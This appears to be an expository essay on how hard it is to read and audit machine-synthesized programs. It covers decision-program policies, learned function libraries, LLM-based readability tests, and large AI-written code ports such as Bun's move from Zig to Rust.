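AlphaEvolve's rule applies one formula to every machine. A policy that should act differently in different circumstances needs tests, and more tests allow finer distinctions but make the program longer. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) addresses this trade-off explicitly. Its system, ProRL, writes programs for job-shop scheduling, where each job in a factory must pass through a series of machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

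ProRL's programs choose among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "do the shortest operation next". The tests use five measures, each between 0 and 1. One of the programs that ProRL found is:

- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST is above zero, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST is above zero, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
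- Otherwise, choose the job whose next operation is shortest.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. The other three measure how unevenly the load is spread across machines (LD), how much the time still needed varies between jobs (JD) and how much the remaining operations vary in length (ST). If all five equal 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to about −0.50 and the second is about 0.60, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining.

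In all 16 groups of benchmark problems in the main comparison, ProRL's programs came closer to the best known schedules than a neural network that chose among the same five rules. For 100 jobs on 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were about 1% longer than the best known, compared with 7% for the network. A more elaborate neural method that generates complete schedules beat ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups, so using readable programs still meant accepting longer schedules in most groups. ProRL also searched for a new program for each scheduling problem, so a factory using it this way would have to keep reading new ones.

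A program's depth is the largest number of tests that it may carry out before it reaches a decision. The program above has depth 2, and Hu and colleagues allow at most 4. They also prove that greater depth permits better policies. If *d* is the depth, the best possible program falls short of the best possible policy of any kind by at most

(*L*₁ + *L*₂) / (1 − γ) × *c*ᵈ.

*L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how much the value of a situation, and of an action taken in it, can change when the situation changes slightly. The number γ sets how much later rewards count. The important part is *c*ᵈ. Each test divides a group of situations in two, and neither part can be larger than a fraction *c* of the original group, where *c* is less than 1. Smaller groups contain more similar situations, so using the same rule of thumb for a whole group does less harm.

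However, the bound can shrink slowly. If there are five measures and each test halves a group along only one of them, it takes five levels to halve the bound and ten to quarter it. A full program with ten levels has 1,024 separate outcomes.

Hu and colleagues give the time a computer needs for one decision as O(*d* · *k* + κ), where *d* is the depth, *k* is the number of measures and κ is the time it takes to apply the chosen rule of thumb. The O means that the time grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Decision time therefore grows at most linearly with depth, while the number of branches that an auditor has to read can double with every level.

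| Depth | Multiplications for one decision (at most) | Tests in a full program | Numbers in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| 6 | 30 | 63 | 378 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,023 | 6,138 |

So the formula greatly understates the effort of an audit. Hu and colleagues justify their limit only by saying that people find large programs hard to understand. They took the number 4 from earlier work on programmatic policies, did not test it on readers, and leave human studies to future research.

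Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, rewrote policies of several kinds in the same plain style of Python. They used the program's running time per decision as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the length of the file as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Among roughly 40,000 small policies, no single kind offered the best compromise between performance and readability on every task, and more readable policies sometimes performed better.

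Kohler and colleagues also cite older user studies in which people found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than trees whose tests are weighted sums. ProRL's tests are weighted sums. An ordinary test such as "Is ST above 0.6?" involves one measure, but the test in the program above also depends on four others. By this standard, even a program of depth 4 could be hard to understand.

### Readable tests of unreadable things

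A factory manager could check the definitions of the measures in ProRL. Such measures are harder to define when the input is an image. Dang-Nhu (2020) points out in *PLANS* that a program could depend on whether a single pixel in an 80 by 80 image exceeds some threshold. That test is explicit, but it does little to help a reader predict when the program will turn left.

One solution is to allow only tests with an obvious meaning, such as "is there an enemy in view?", and to train a neural network to answer them. Suppose that a warehouse robot runs this program:

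```
if person_ahead(camera_image):
    stop
else:
    move forward
```

Everyone can understand these four lines, but *person_ahead* is a neural network trained on labelled photographs. If it misses one person in a thousand and the robot meets 500 people a day, the robot will fail to stop for somebody about once every two days. Nobody can learn this rate from the code, or find out whether most of the people missed are crouching or carrying large boxes. We can easily prove that the robot stops whenever *person_ahead* returns "true", but proving that it stops whenever a person is ahead would require a precise definition of which images contain a person, and nobody has one.

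The readable part is still useful because it shows that safety depends on one function. An engineer can test that function thoroughly, or add a line above it that stops the robot whenever a distance sensor detects something within a metre. If the sensor and brakes work, the robot will then stop for nearby people whatever the network does. This is the same idea as verifying a program while treating the network's output as arbitrary.

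In Dang-Nhu's own system, the neural network's mistakes affect the program before it runs. The system writes a program that captures how an agent behaves in a set of videos. The network first describes each video in terms of actions and simple facts, such as whether the way ahead is clear, and a solver then looks for a program that fits. The solver guarantees that its program fits every description it receives, but the descriptions may be wrong. In tests with a shooting game, each program to be recovered had 25 videos, and for more than 99% of the programs the network made a mistake in at least one of them. Dang-Nhu discarded the videos about which the network was least confident. This improved the results, but the guarantee still depended on the network.

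In other systems the opaque part has no meaningful name, as can also happen with functions that a synthesizer invents. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play video games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*. A neural network first reduces the last few frames of the game to 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree uses only those. In one example, the tree checks in turn whether F13 is at most 0.81 (it is 6.81), F7 is at most 1.97 (it is 0) and F11 is at most 20.08 (it is 11.71), then chooses action 7. The trees scored almost exactly as well as two of the networks they imitated. They are easy to follow, but they don't show whether the agent is running away from a ghost or heading for fruit.

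Qian and colleagues acknowledge this "semantic opacity" and hope to give the features meanings in future work. The same method produced clearer trees for a spacecraft-landing game whose inputs are quantities such as speed and angle. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning (2025)*, which covers decision trees that assign treatments to people, accordingly requires naming interpretability as well as structural interpretability.

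### Explaining a program well enough to rebuild it

Researchers who synthesize policies often print one or two of them and declare them interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, complained about this habit and proposed a cheap test in which a language model, GPT-4, takes the place of human readers:

1. One copy of the model receives the program and a description of its programming language. It has to explain the program in ordinary words, without programming jargon and without going through the code line by line.
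2. A second copy checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new one.
3. A third copy receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It makes five attempts to write a program that does what the explanation describes.
4. The researchers run the original and the five new programs and compare what they do. The best match determines the score.

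The ban on line-by-line explanations is essential because, without it, the first copy could dictate any program to the third, even a neural network with all its weights, and the score would be high without anyone understanding the program.

To find out whether the test works, Bashir and colleagues collected ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting and finding prime numbers. They also collected programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for deliberately obscure code. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten of the plain programs and none of the obscure ones.

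The researchers then used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. A synthesizer wrote twenty of the policies, and human programmers wrote ten. The researchers made harder versions by adding lines that had no effect on play, 10 or 23 to the synthesized policies and 38 or 71 to the human ones. They measured how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result (win, draw or loss) against a set of opponents.

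| Policies | Comparison | No added lines | Fewer added lines | More added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | same action | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Synthesized | same result | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Human-written | same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as the clutter increases, as they should if the test measures readability. With 23 lines added to the synthesized policies, the explanations were no better than a policy picked at random from the same set, which would choose the same action 73% of the time and get the same result 62% of the time. The added lines did not change the policies' behaviour. Synthesizers can also leave useless lines in their programs, as the spinning Karel robot shows, so a short policy may be harder to understand than it needs to be.

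A high score means that a plain-language summary can preserve most of what a program does in the situations tested, but the summary may still omit something important. In one synthesized policy, the order of the loops gives training workers priority over everything else that uses resources. GPT-4's explanation left this out, so the policy rebuilt from it lacked the priority, but it behaved identically in the tests. At the start of these games, the player has no barracks and too few resources to build one, so there is nothing else to spend resources on. In a game that began with a barracks, the two policies might act differently, and someone who had read only the explanation would not expect the difference.

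The results are also weaker evidence about people than about GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues note that the model may know more about strategy games than a beginner hoping to learn from the policy, and less about an unusual programming language than the specialists who use it. For a standard task such as finding prime numbers, the model may only need to recognise the task and write a familiar solution. A current model might well rebuild some of the obscure programs that GPT-4 could not, but they would be no easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with human readers as the best evidence.

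Qian and colleagues designed one such study for their *Ms. Pac-Man* tree. They showed 50 people the tree alongside situations from the game, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy and response time, and after four rounds the participants rated how much they trusted the tree. The study directly tests whether people can follow the program's structure, but a participant who has the 16 numbers can answer every question correctly by comparing them with the thresholds, without knowing what F13 measures.

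## Function libraries invented by a synthesizer

A person who has learned the Karel language can read any program written in it, because its actions and perceptions never change. Some synthesizers, however, extend their language as they work. When the same piece of code recurs in their programs, they turn it into a function that later programs can call like a built-in operation. These functions are called learned abstractions, and building a collection of them to use in later programs is called library learning. People who read those programs have to keep learning new functions that no person chose.

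### Sorting a list in five calls

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, introduced a library-learning system of the same name. It typically trains on 100 to 200 tasks, each with a few examples of what the program should do, and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, preferring programs that are short in its current language.
2. It looks for pieces that the successful programs have in common, and adds the most useful ones to its library.
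3. It trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which functions the solution will need. The training material includes tasks that the system makes up by running random programs from its own library. The network then guides the next search.

The common pieces may not look alike at first. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number, each with its own complicated low-level code. DreamCoder searches about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting these two programs and finds versions that share the pattern "do something to every element", which programmers call *map*.

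DreamCoder's later functions build on its earlier ones. While working on lists of numbers, it first invented *filter*, which keeps the elements that pass a test. It used *filter* to find the largest element of a list, used that to find the *n*th largest, and used that to sort. The sorting program makes five function calls and essentially takes the *n*th largest number for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the language that DreamCoder started with, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

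Ellis and colleagues describe these layers of code as "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans", and their results provide some support. DreamCoder learned functions for polygons, circles and spirals from drawing tasks. It also learned functions that a physicist would recognise at once from numerical data on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It started with only arithmetic and general operations on lists, and built up the inner product and other parts of vector algebra, then a general inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electrostatic force.

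However, the researchers found these functions by looking through the libraries themselves, which doesn't show that other readers could find them or that the remaining functions are equally clear. People had also organised the tasks around the concepts in question. The physical laws came from revision sheets for school and medical-school exams, and physicists have probably already named anything that recurs across such a sheet.

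### Nine symbols in ten programs

DreamCoder decides what to keep by compression. It prefers the library that minimises the length of the library plus the length of all the programs rewritten to use it. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, presented a tool called Stitch that pursues the same goal 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. For each candidate function *f*, it tries to minimise

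size of *f* + total size of the programs after rewriting them with *f*.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, applied Stitch to programs that edit words. One piece that it extracted was

(or a (or e (or i (or o u)))),

which matches any vowel. It consists of four *or*s and five letters, so nine symbols. If ten programs contain it, it takes up 90 symbols. As a function, it takes up nine symbols once and one more in each program that calls it, which makes 19. In general, turning a fixed piece of *s* symbols with *n* uses into a function saves

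*sn* − (*s* + *n*) = (*s* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1 symbols.

| Piece of code | Symbols | Uses | Total if written out | Total with a function | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, e, i, o or u | 9 | 10 | 90 | 19 | 71 |
| not a vowel | 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| any three symbols | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The formula depends only on length and frequency. Consonants are as familiar as vowels, but once the library has a function for vowels, "not a vowel" is so short that naming it shortens programs very little. Grand and colleagues limited each library to ten functions. The library they print for editing words has a function for vowels and another that replaces a word's first letter if it is a consonant, but none for consonants. A person who defined "vowel" would probably have defined "consonant" too.

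Conversely, a piece of code can be worth keeping without corresponding to any concept. Bowers and colleagues introduce Stitch with three small programs, which calculate

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2;
- 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*), for every *x* in a list;
- 2 × (3 + *x* × (2 + 1)).

In a toy example, Stitch extracts the function 3 + *αβ*, where *α* and *β* can be anything. This shortens the programs from 25 symbols to 19, but the function takes five symbols, so the total falls by only one. Mathematicians have no name for "three plus a product" and no obvious reason to want one. Stitch scores functions in real collections in essentially the same way.

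To find such a function, Stitch starts with an empty template and fills it in step by step, for example from "anything" to "3 + anything" to "3 + *αβ*". At each step it tracks the places in the programs that still fit the template. It abandons a template if shrinking all those places to nothing would still save less than the best function found so far. On eight collections of graphics programs, the resulting libraries made programs not used to build them shorter by an average factor of 2.55 to 11.57, depending on the collection. The procedure does not check whether a person could say what a function is for.

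### Functions inside functions

Stitch numbers its functions instead of naming them. Four from the word-editing library look like this in plainer notation:

```
fn_42 = a or e or i or o or u
fn_44(word, p, q) = q, then p, then word without its first letter
fn_46(word, new, pattern) = new if the first letter of word
                            fits pattern, otherwise word
fn_51(p, q, word) = fn_46(word, fn_44(word, q, p), not fn_42)
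```

The last function's body has only eight symbols, but a reader learns almost nothing from it alone. To work out that the function turns "table" into "iqable" when *p* is "i" and *q* is "q", they have to look up three other definitions and keep track of the inputs as their order changes. Written out in full in the original language, the function has 26 symbols but can be read from beginning to end.

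Human programmers also build functions out of other functions, and usually find that this makes code easier to read. Someone who sees a call to *sort* doesn't need to read its definition, because the name describes what the function does and experience suggests that it works. When a function has only a number for a name, the reader has to work through the definitions in each layer down to the built-in operations. DreamCoder's function for the *n*th largest element is four layers deep. If every function in a four-layer library called two different functions from the layer below, understanding one at the top could require reading 14 other definitions.

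Designers also have a reason to want deep libraries. Across DreamCoder's experiments, library depth and the share of tasks solved had a correlation of 0.79, so the layering that makes a library hard to read without good names tends to accompany better performance.

### A language model meets unnamed functions

Grand and colleagues discovered by accident how much missing function names can matter. In their system, LILO, a language model writes programs from task descriptions in words, and Stitch then extracts functions for the model to use in later programs. They expected this library to help the model, but in early experiments it hindered it. They suspected that rewriting programs with unnamed functions had made the code obscure.

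They therefore gave each function, with examples of its use, to a second language model, which wrote a name and a short description. It named the vowel function *vowel_regex* (a "regex", or regular expression, is a pattern that matches text). They tested the system on editing words, answering questions about scenes of coloured objects, and drawing with a simulated pen. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

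| What the model received | Editing words | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.13 | 88.67 | 32.13 |
| Library of unnamed functions | 53.20 | 85.76 | 21.02 |
| Library with names and descriptions | 62.93 | 88.03 | 21.02 |

The unnamed functions lowered the average by 22.93 points for editing words, 2.91 for scenes and 11.11 for drawing. (Grand and colleagues give the first figure as 30.60, the difference between the best runs.) Names and descriptions recovered 9.73, 2.27 and 0.00 points. The effect on word editing is more convincing than the effects on scenes and drawing, which are uncertain because the runs varied so much. With unnamed functions, the standard deviation for drawing was 20.88 points, almost as large as the average.

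Even with documentation, the model did worse on average than with no library. The full version of LILO reached 77.07%, 96.76% and 48.95%, but it also searches systematically through possible programs. A language model with the same kind of search and no library reached 76.60%, 96.44% and 37.84%, so the library made a noticeable difference only in drawing.

Grand and colleagues also gave the finished libraries to a search algorithm that tries out combinations of functions and ignores their names. With the unnamed libraries, it solved 50.73% of the word-editing tasks, compared with 22.00% in the original language. The figure rose from 29.13% to 93.85% for scenes and from 0.90% to 30.63% for drawing. A function can evidently be very helpful to a machine that tests thousands of programs and still hinder a reader who has to know what it does before using it.

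The readers in this experiment were language models, so the results bear on people only indirectly. Codex, which wrote the programs, is now several generations old, and newer models may be better at working out what an unnamed function does. A person can also run a function on a few inputs and spend an afternoon studying it. But people get tired of looking up definitions, and Grand and colleagues note that DreamCoder's libraries are hard to decipher without knowing both the subject and the mathematical notation the code is written in.

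### How one bad description leads to others

Machine-written names can also be wrong, as labels on a causal diagram can. Grand and colleagues examined several functions from the drawing library and found three kinds of trouble:

- **Function 27** draws polygons. Its description correctly explains that it works by "incrementing the angle of each side on each iteration", but its name refers to moving and rotating in a loop, so a reader has to work out that the result is a polygon.
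- **Function 31** has a description that repeats the idea of an increasing angle. More than one angle is involved here, and the description doesn't make clear which one it means.
- **Function 34** also draws polygons. Its description has a length doubling, when in fact the length stays the same.

The errors spread because the model documents the functions in order, and its input includes the names and descriptions it has already written. This is meant to keep the documentation consistent. For instance, the model was able to name function 51 *replace_consonant_with_substring* because it had already documented function 42 as standing for vowels. But it can also reuse a phrase that fits one function for another where the phrase is vague or false.

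The word-editing library contains an even clearer case. Its language uses a full stop to mean "any letter", so splitting a word at "." breaks it into single letters. But according to the description of function 44, the pieces of text "are separated by periods", and five of the next six descriptions contain the same mistake. Someone who believed them would expect these functions to leave "table" whole, since it contains no full stops.

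Function 44 also has a misleading name, *replace_first_occurrence*. Given the inputs "apple", "b" and "q", it removes the first letter of "apple", whatever it is, and puts "q" and "b" in front, as the definition above shows. It returns "qbpple". A reader going by the name would expect it to look for the first "b" in "apple", find none and return the word unchanged. Function 51 calls function 44, so a reader who relies on the names will misunderstand both.

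These mistakes are easy to catch in a library of ten functions, because the code is right next to the description and anyone can run it. The check could even be automated with the rebuilding test that Bashir and colleagues used on game-playing policies. Grand and colleagues suggest verifying the descriptions in future work. Without such a check, an auditor may not bother to read the code of a function named *replace_first_occurrence*, though they would know they had to if it were named *fn_44*.

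### Which functions people would keep

A library would be easier to read if it contained the functions that the reader would have chosen. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of people and machines. Sixty people built a series of black-and-white patterns on a 10 by 10 grid by combining basic shapes, for example by adding, subtracting or reflecting them. Participants could save anything they had built as a "helper" and use it in later patterns. All but two saved at least one, and helpers roughly halved the number of steps per pattern.

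Half of the participants worked through 14 patterns, each extending an earlier one. The other half worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The four patterns in each group combined the same hidden part with another shape in different ways. The participants were not told about this.

The researchers compared people with a model that works like DreamCoder and scores a possible helper by multiplying its size by the number of past solutions that contain it. Suppose the hidden part takes three symbols and a complete pattern takes five. After the first pattern of a group, the complete pattern scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the hidden part scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the model ranks the complete pattern as the better one to save, even though it won't be needed again. After the second pattern, the hidden part scores higher, at 3 × 2 = 6. A person who guesses that the hidden part will recur can save it after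 the first pattern.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues judged the helpers by how much they would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including patterns still to come. In the first experiment, people and the DreamCoder-like model both came close to the best possible choice, so compression of past tasks could explain what people did. In the second, people's helpers were still close to the best, but the model's were consistently worse.

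Of the study's five other models, three failed to finish at least one of the two series. One of these saved nothing, one saved only completed patterns, and one saved pieces at random. The other two used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write programs and helpers in Python, one with a record of earlier patterns and one without. They saved some of the same regular shapes as people, but their helpers were less useful than people's in both experiments.

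The researchers conclude that people save the helpers they expect to need. This is plausible, but they ruled out some alternatives without testing it directly, since they did not build a model that predicts future tasks. They also represented people by the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes, so the typical participant may have chosen less well than the group. Finally, they measured which helpers people create, but did not test whether people find a library easier to read when it contains the helpers they would have created.

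Still, the result suggests a more precise explanation of why compression can fail to produce human concepts. People's helpers compressed well when later tasks were counted too. Concepts such as "consonant" may likewise be useful because people apply them in many ways over a lifetime, and a synthesizer with a few hundred tasks sees very few of those uses. It is more likely to find such a concept if its tasks cover more of what people do with it.

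A tool can also suggest functions that would improve a program's speed or accuracy, and leave the final decision to people. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) describes GrowLibm, which does this for scientific software. It looks for short formulas that recur in a program, such as log((1 + *x*)/(1 − *x*)) in a library for drawing maps, and estimates how much faster or more accurate the program would become if each had its own function. A human expert then writes the most promising functions. In one map calculation, two of them raised accuracy from 56.0% to 93.5%. At least one person understands every function in such a library, but an expert has to spend time on each one.

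### Twenty thousand lemmas and one reuse

Stitch's functions may be obscure, but programs do use them, because Stitch won't produce a function that appears in only one program and so saves nothing. Some newer systems skip compression and ask a language model to write functions that might be useful later. LEGO-Prover does this for mathematics. It turns proofs written in ordinary language into formal proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. One part of the system attempts the proofs, while another writes and improves lemmas, small theorems meant to help with many different problems. The LEGO-Prover paper reports that the system solved more problems than earlier methods, and credits the growing library.

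In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) used the published records to trace the more than 20,000 lemmas that LEGO-Prover had produced. Only 1,233 were in the material given to the system for its successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

They found much the same in TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematics problems. On 3,201 test questions, it learned 15 functions and successfully reused them three times, once to test for a perfect square and twice to test for a prime number. Without access to the library, but with the same number of attempts at each question, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects they tried. They suspect that the questions are too varied for a shared library to add much to Python's standard libraries.

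A lemma that no proof copies might still be useful as an example to imitate. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), by the same team, examined this possibility by rerunning LEGO-Prover with three OpenAI models. With GPT-4o mini, the system found 189 successful proofs. Thirteen of them contained a lemma from the library word for word, so the model could use the lemmas it was given. But no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and only one lemma's name did. That match was spurious, because the name belonged to a faulty step that an automatic repair had replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof.

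To look for looser borrowing, the researchers measured how much of each lemma's text appeared in a proof in the same order. Lemmas the model had received resembled its proofs more closely than lemmas it had not, which suggests that it borrowed from them. The difference disappeared when they counted only lemmas that resembled at least two proofs, so the model seems to have used lemmas as notes for individual problems.

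LEGO-Prover did better than simpler methods in earlier comparisons, but these counted only the number of attempts at each proof, and LEGO-Prover also uses a lot of computing to write and improve lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that one attempt by LEGO-Prover takes about 6 times as much computing as one by a simpler method that just asks the model for a formal proof and repairs it automatically. With o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, it takes 14 times as much. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

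| Model | Share of test problems used | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

For GPT-4o and o3-mini, the library seems to help only when cost is ignored. The tests with these two models covered only part of the problem set. All three models are also far behind current ones, which might make better use of a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming to have built a library-learning system measure how often it reuses its functions and compare it with alternatives that cost the same.

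Unlike the libraries of DreamCoder and Stitch, LEGO-Prover's library consists of named lemmas that state mathematical facts, and Isabelle has checked that they are true. But about 94% of the lemmas played no part in LEGO-Prover's recorded solutions, so most of the library doesn't help explain how the system proves theorems.

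## Programs too large for anyone to read

A patient reader can get through ten badly named functions in an afternoon. Commercial programs are thousands of times longer, and companies have relied for decades on software that no single person has read all of. One of the first AI systems with this problem consisted entirely of explicit rules.

### Six thousand rules for assembling computers

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, about 90 in a typical system, so somebody had to check that each order would work. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program, also called R1, that does this for one DEC model, the VAX-11/780. The program works out what changes an order needs and draws diagrams of how the parts fit together. DEC's manufacturing organisation was using R1 regularly by April 1980, and the production version later became known as XCON.

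R1 is an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists. Its if-then rules all read and change the same memory. At each step, the program finds the rules whose conditions match the memory's contents and carries out one of them.

Suppose one rule puts tape drives in the cabinet next to the processor if there is room. DEC then starts selling a disk drive with a short cable, so an engineer adds a rule that puts it in the same cabinet. Both rules are sensible, but an order for both drives may now fail because the disk drive takes the space the tape drive needs. The engineer has changed how the program handles tape drives without editing, or perhaps even reading, the rule about them.

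*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) also names maintenance as the most serious drawback of R1's rules, because keeping them up to date, consistent and valid took so much effort.

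A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but the text of a rule doesn't list the others that compete for the same cabinet. XCON's maintainers could read any rule, but they couldn't tell from its text everything that would happen if they changed it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

People wrote XCON's rules over several years, but AI systems can now write far more code in a few days. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He ran about 64 copies of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at once. At their fastest, they wrote 1,300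 lines a minute.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and read over the resulting guide. During the port, he monitored the output for problems. He also compared a lot of the new code with the old, but by no means all of it. For the rest, he relied on several substitutes for reading:

- The old program showed what the new one should do. Claude translated it file by file and kept its structure, so a reviewer could compare the two versions side by side.
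- Bun's test suite worked with either version, because its authors had written it in a third language, TypeScript. On Linux it ran about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks.
- The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors after the first draft.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They did not see the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.

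The reviewers caught some serious mistakes. In one case, the new code compiled without errors but would have freed memory that another library was still using.

Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and then stopped working, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In simplified form:

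```
Zig:    assert(add(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(add(file) == expected)
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it is in the right position. In Zig, every version of the program adds the file. In Rust, the compiler removes a *debug_assert!* and everything inside its brackets from the release version, so that version never adds the file. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while somebody is editing it worked in the debug version that developers use but broke in the release version. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too.

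Another regression would have been easier to spot by reading. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying the value was temporary. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Anyone who read the comment would have known the work was unfinished, but the tests evidently never used enough files to reach the limit.

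Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be sufficient for a million lines of "unreviewed slop" in Rust. Kelley created Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, but the question is fair. Part of the answer is that a port only has to behave as the old program did, so it may inherit bugs that the tests missed in the Zig version without being any worse. But tests can't catch changes to behaviour they don't cover, which is how the 19 regressions got through. Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on whether review by other copies of the same model counts. Those copies may share the blind spots of the copy that wrote the code, and they also missed the regressions.

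Rust also reduces how much people have to read to check for one kind of mistake. Many of Bun's old bugs involved releasing memory too early, twice or never. The Rust compiler rules out the first two except in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines. A person who reads 300 lines an hour could read those in 90 hours. They might also need to read some of the surrounding code, since an unsafe section can depend on it, but they could ignore most of the program. The marks don't help anyone find other mistakes, such as the missing file.

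People also disagree about what will happen when the program needs repairs. Liu (2026), writing two days after the merge, imagined an engineer facing a strange bug six months later in a system nobody has ever really understood. Sumner answers that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one, because Claude translated it so literally. That is reasonable for a port, but it wouldn't apply to half a million lines an AI system had written from scratch.

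### Replacing a program piece by piece

GitHub's Copilot runtime is ordinary code that surrounds a neural network and runs the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's AI coding assistant. In about 14.5 weeks, GitHub moved it from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust, most of which AI agents wrote (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). Toub led the work and his colleagues reviewed it, but no human read all of the code (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

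Sumner replaced all of Bun at once, whereas GitHub made the change gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). Old and new code worked together during the migration, and GitHub kept releasing new versions. If something broke after a pull request, engineers could first check what it had changed. But the pull requests were still large. The 800,000 lines average 6,250 per pull request, which would take about 21 hours to read at 300 lines an hour.

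Smaller programs can be handled in smaller steps. *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust* describes Danjou's month-long port of a Python command-line tool to Rust, split into pull requests of a few hundred lines each. An AI model wrote the code and the tests. Danjou could not write Rust, but he could run the old and new versions side by side and compare their behavior, using the old version as the standard for correctness. He estimates that without the reviewing, generating the code would have taken only a few days.

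An old program can serve as a standard for a new one only in situations where somebody compares them. The old code is also often no longer a full description of how the system behaves, because other services and other teams' expectations affect that behavior too (Osmani, 2026, *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*).

### Thirteen million lines and a one-line theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Anthropic has since announced a complete proof written by Claude in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an article by the software security company Trail of Bits.

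This is more than sixteen times the length of the new Bun, yet people have to read much less of it before they can trust it. They need to check that the theorem at the end is the one they care about, and in this case it fits on a line or two and uses only basic arithmetic. They also need to check which axioms the proof relies on, which Lean can list. Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let through an absurdly short "proof" of the same theorem, with one suspicious extra axiom, and recommends looking at this list.

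The other lines can be ugly and repetitive. The proof checker should reject any invalid step, and if every step is valid, a clumsy lemma cannot make the theorem false. People can trust the proof of the fifth busy beaver value for the same reason.

Bun has no short statement of what it should do. A complete one would have to describe everything a JavaScript program can use Bun to do, including how Bun should handle malformed requests and network failures. Without that statement, a proof checker has nothing to check the program against, and any of Bun's 780,000 lines could matter to somebody.

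Someone who reads only the theorem can know that it is true, but not why. To understand why, mathematicians still have the proofs that people wrote for each other. But an AI system could produce millions of lines of Lean for a theorem that no human has ever proved, and people could then be just as confident in the result without having any idea why it holds.

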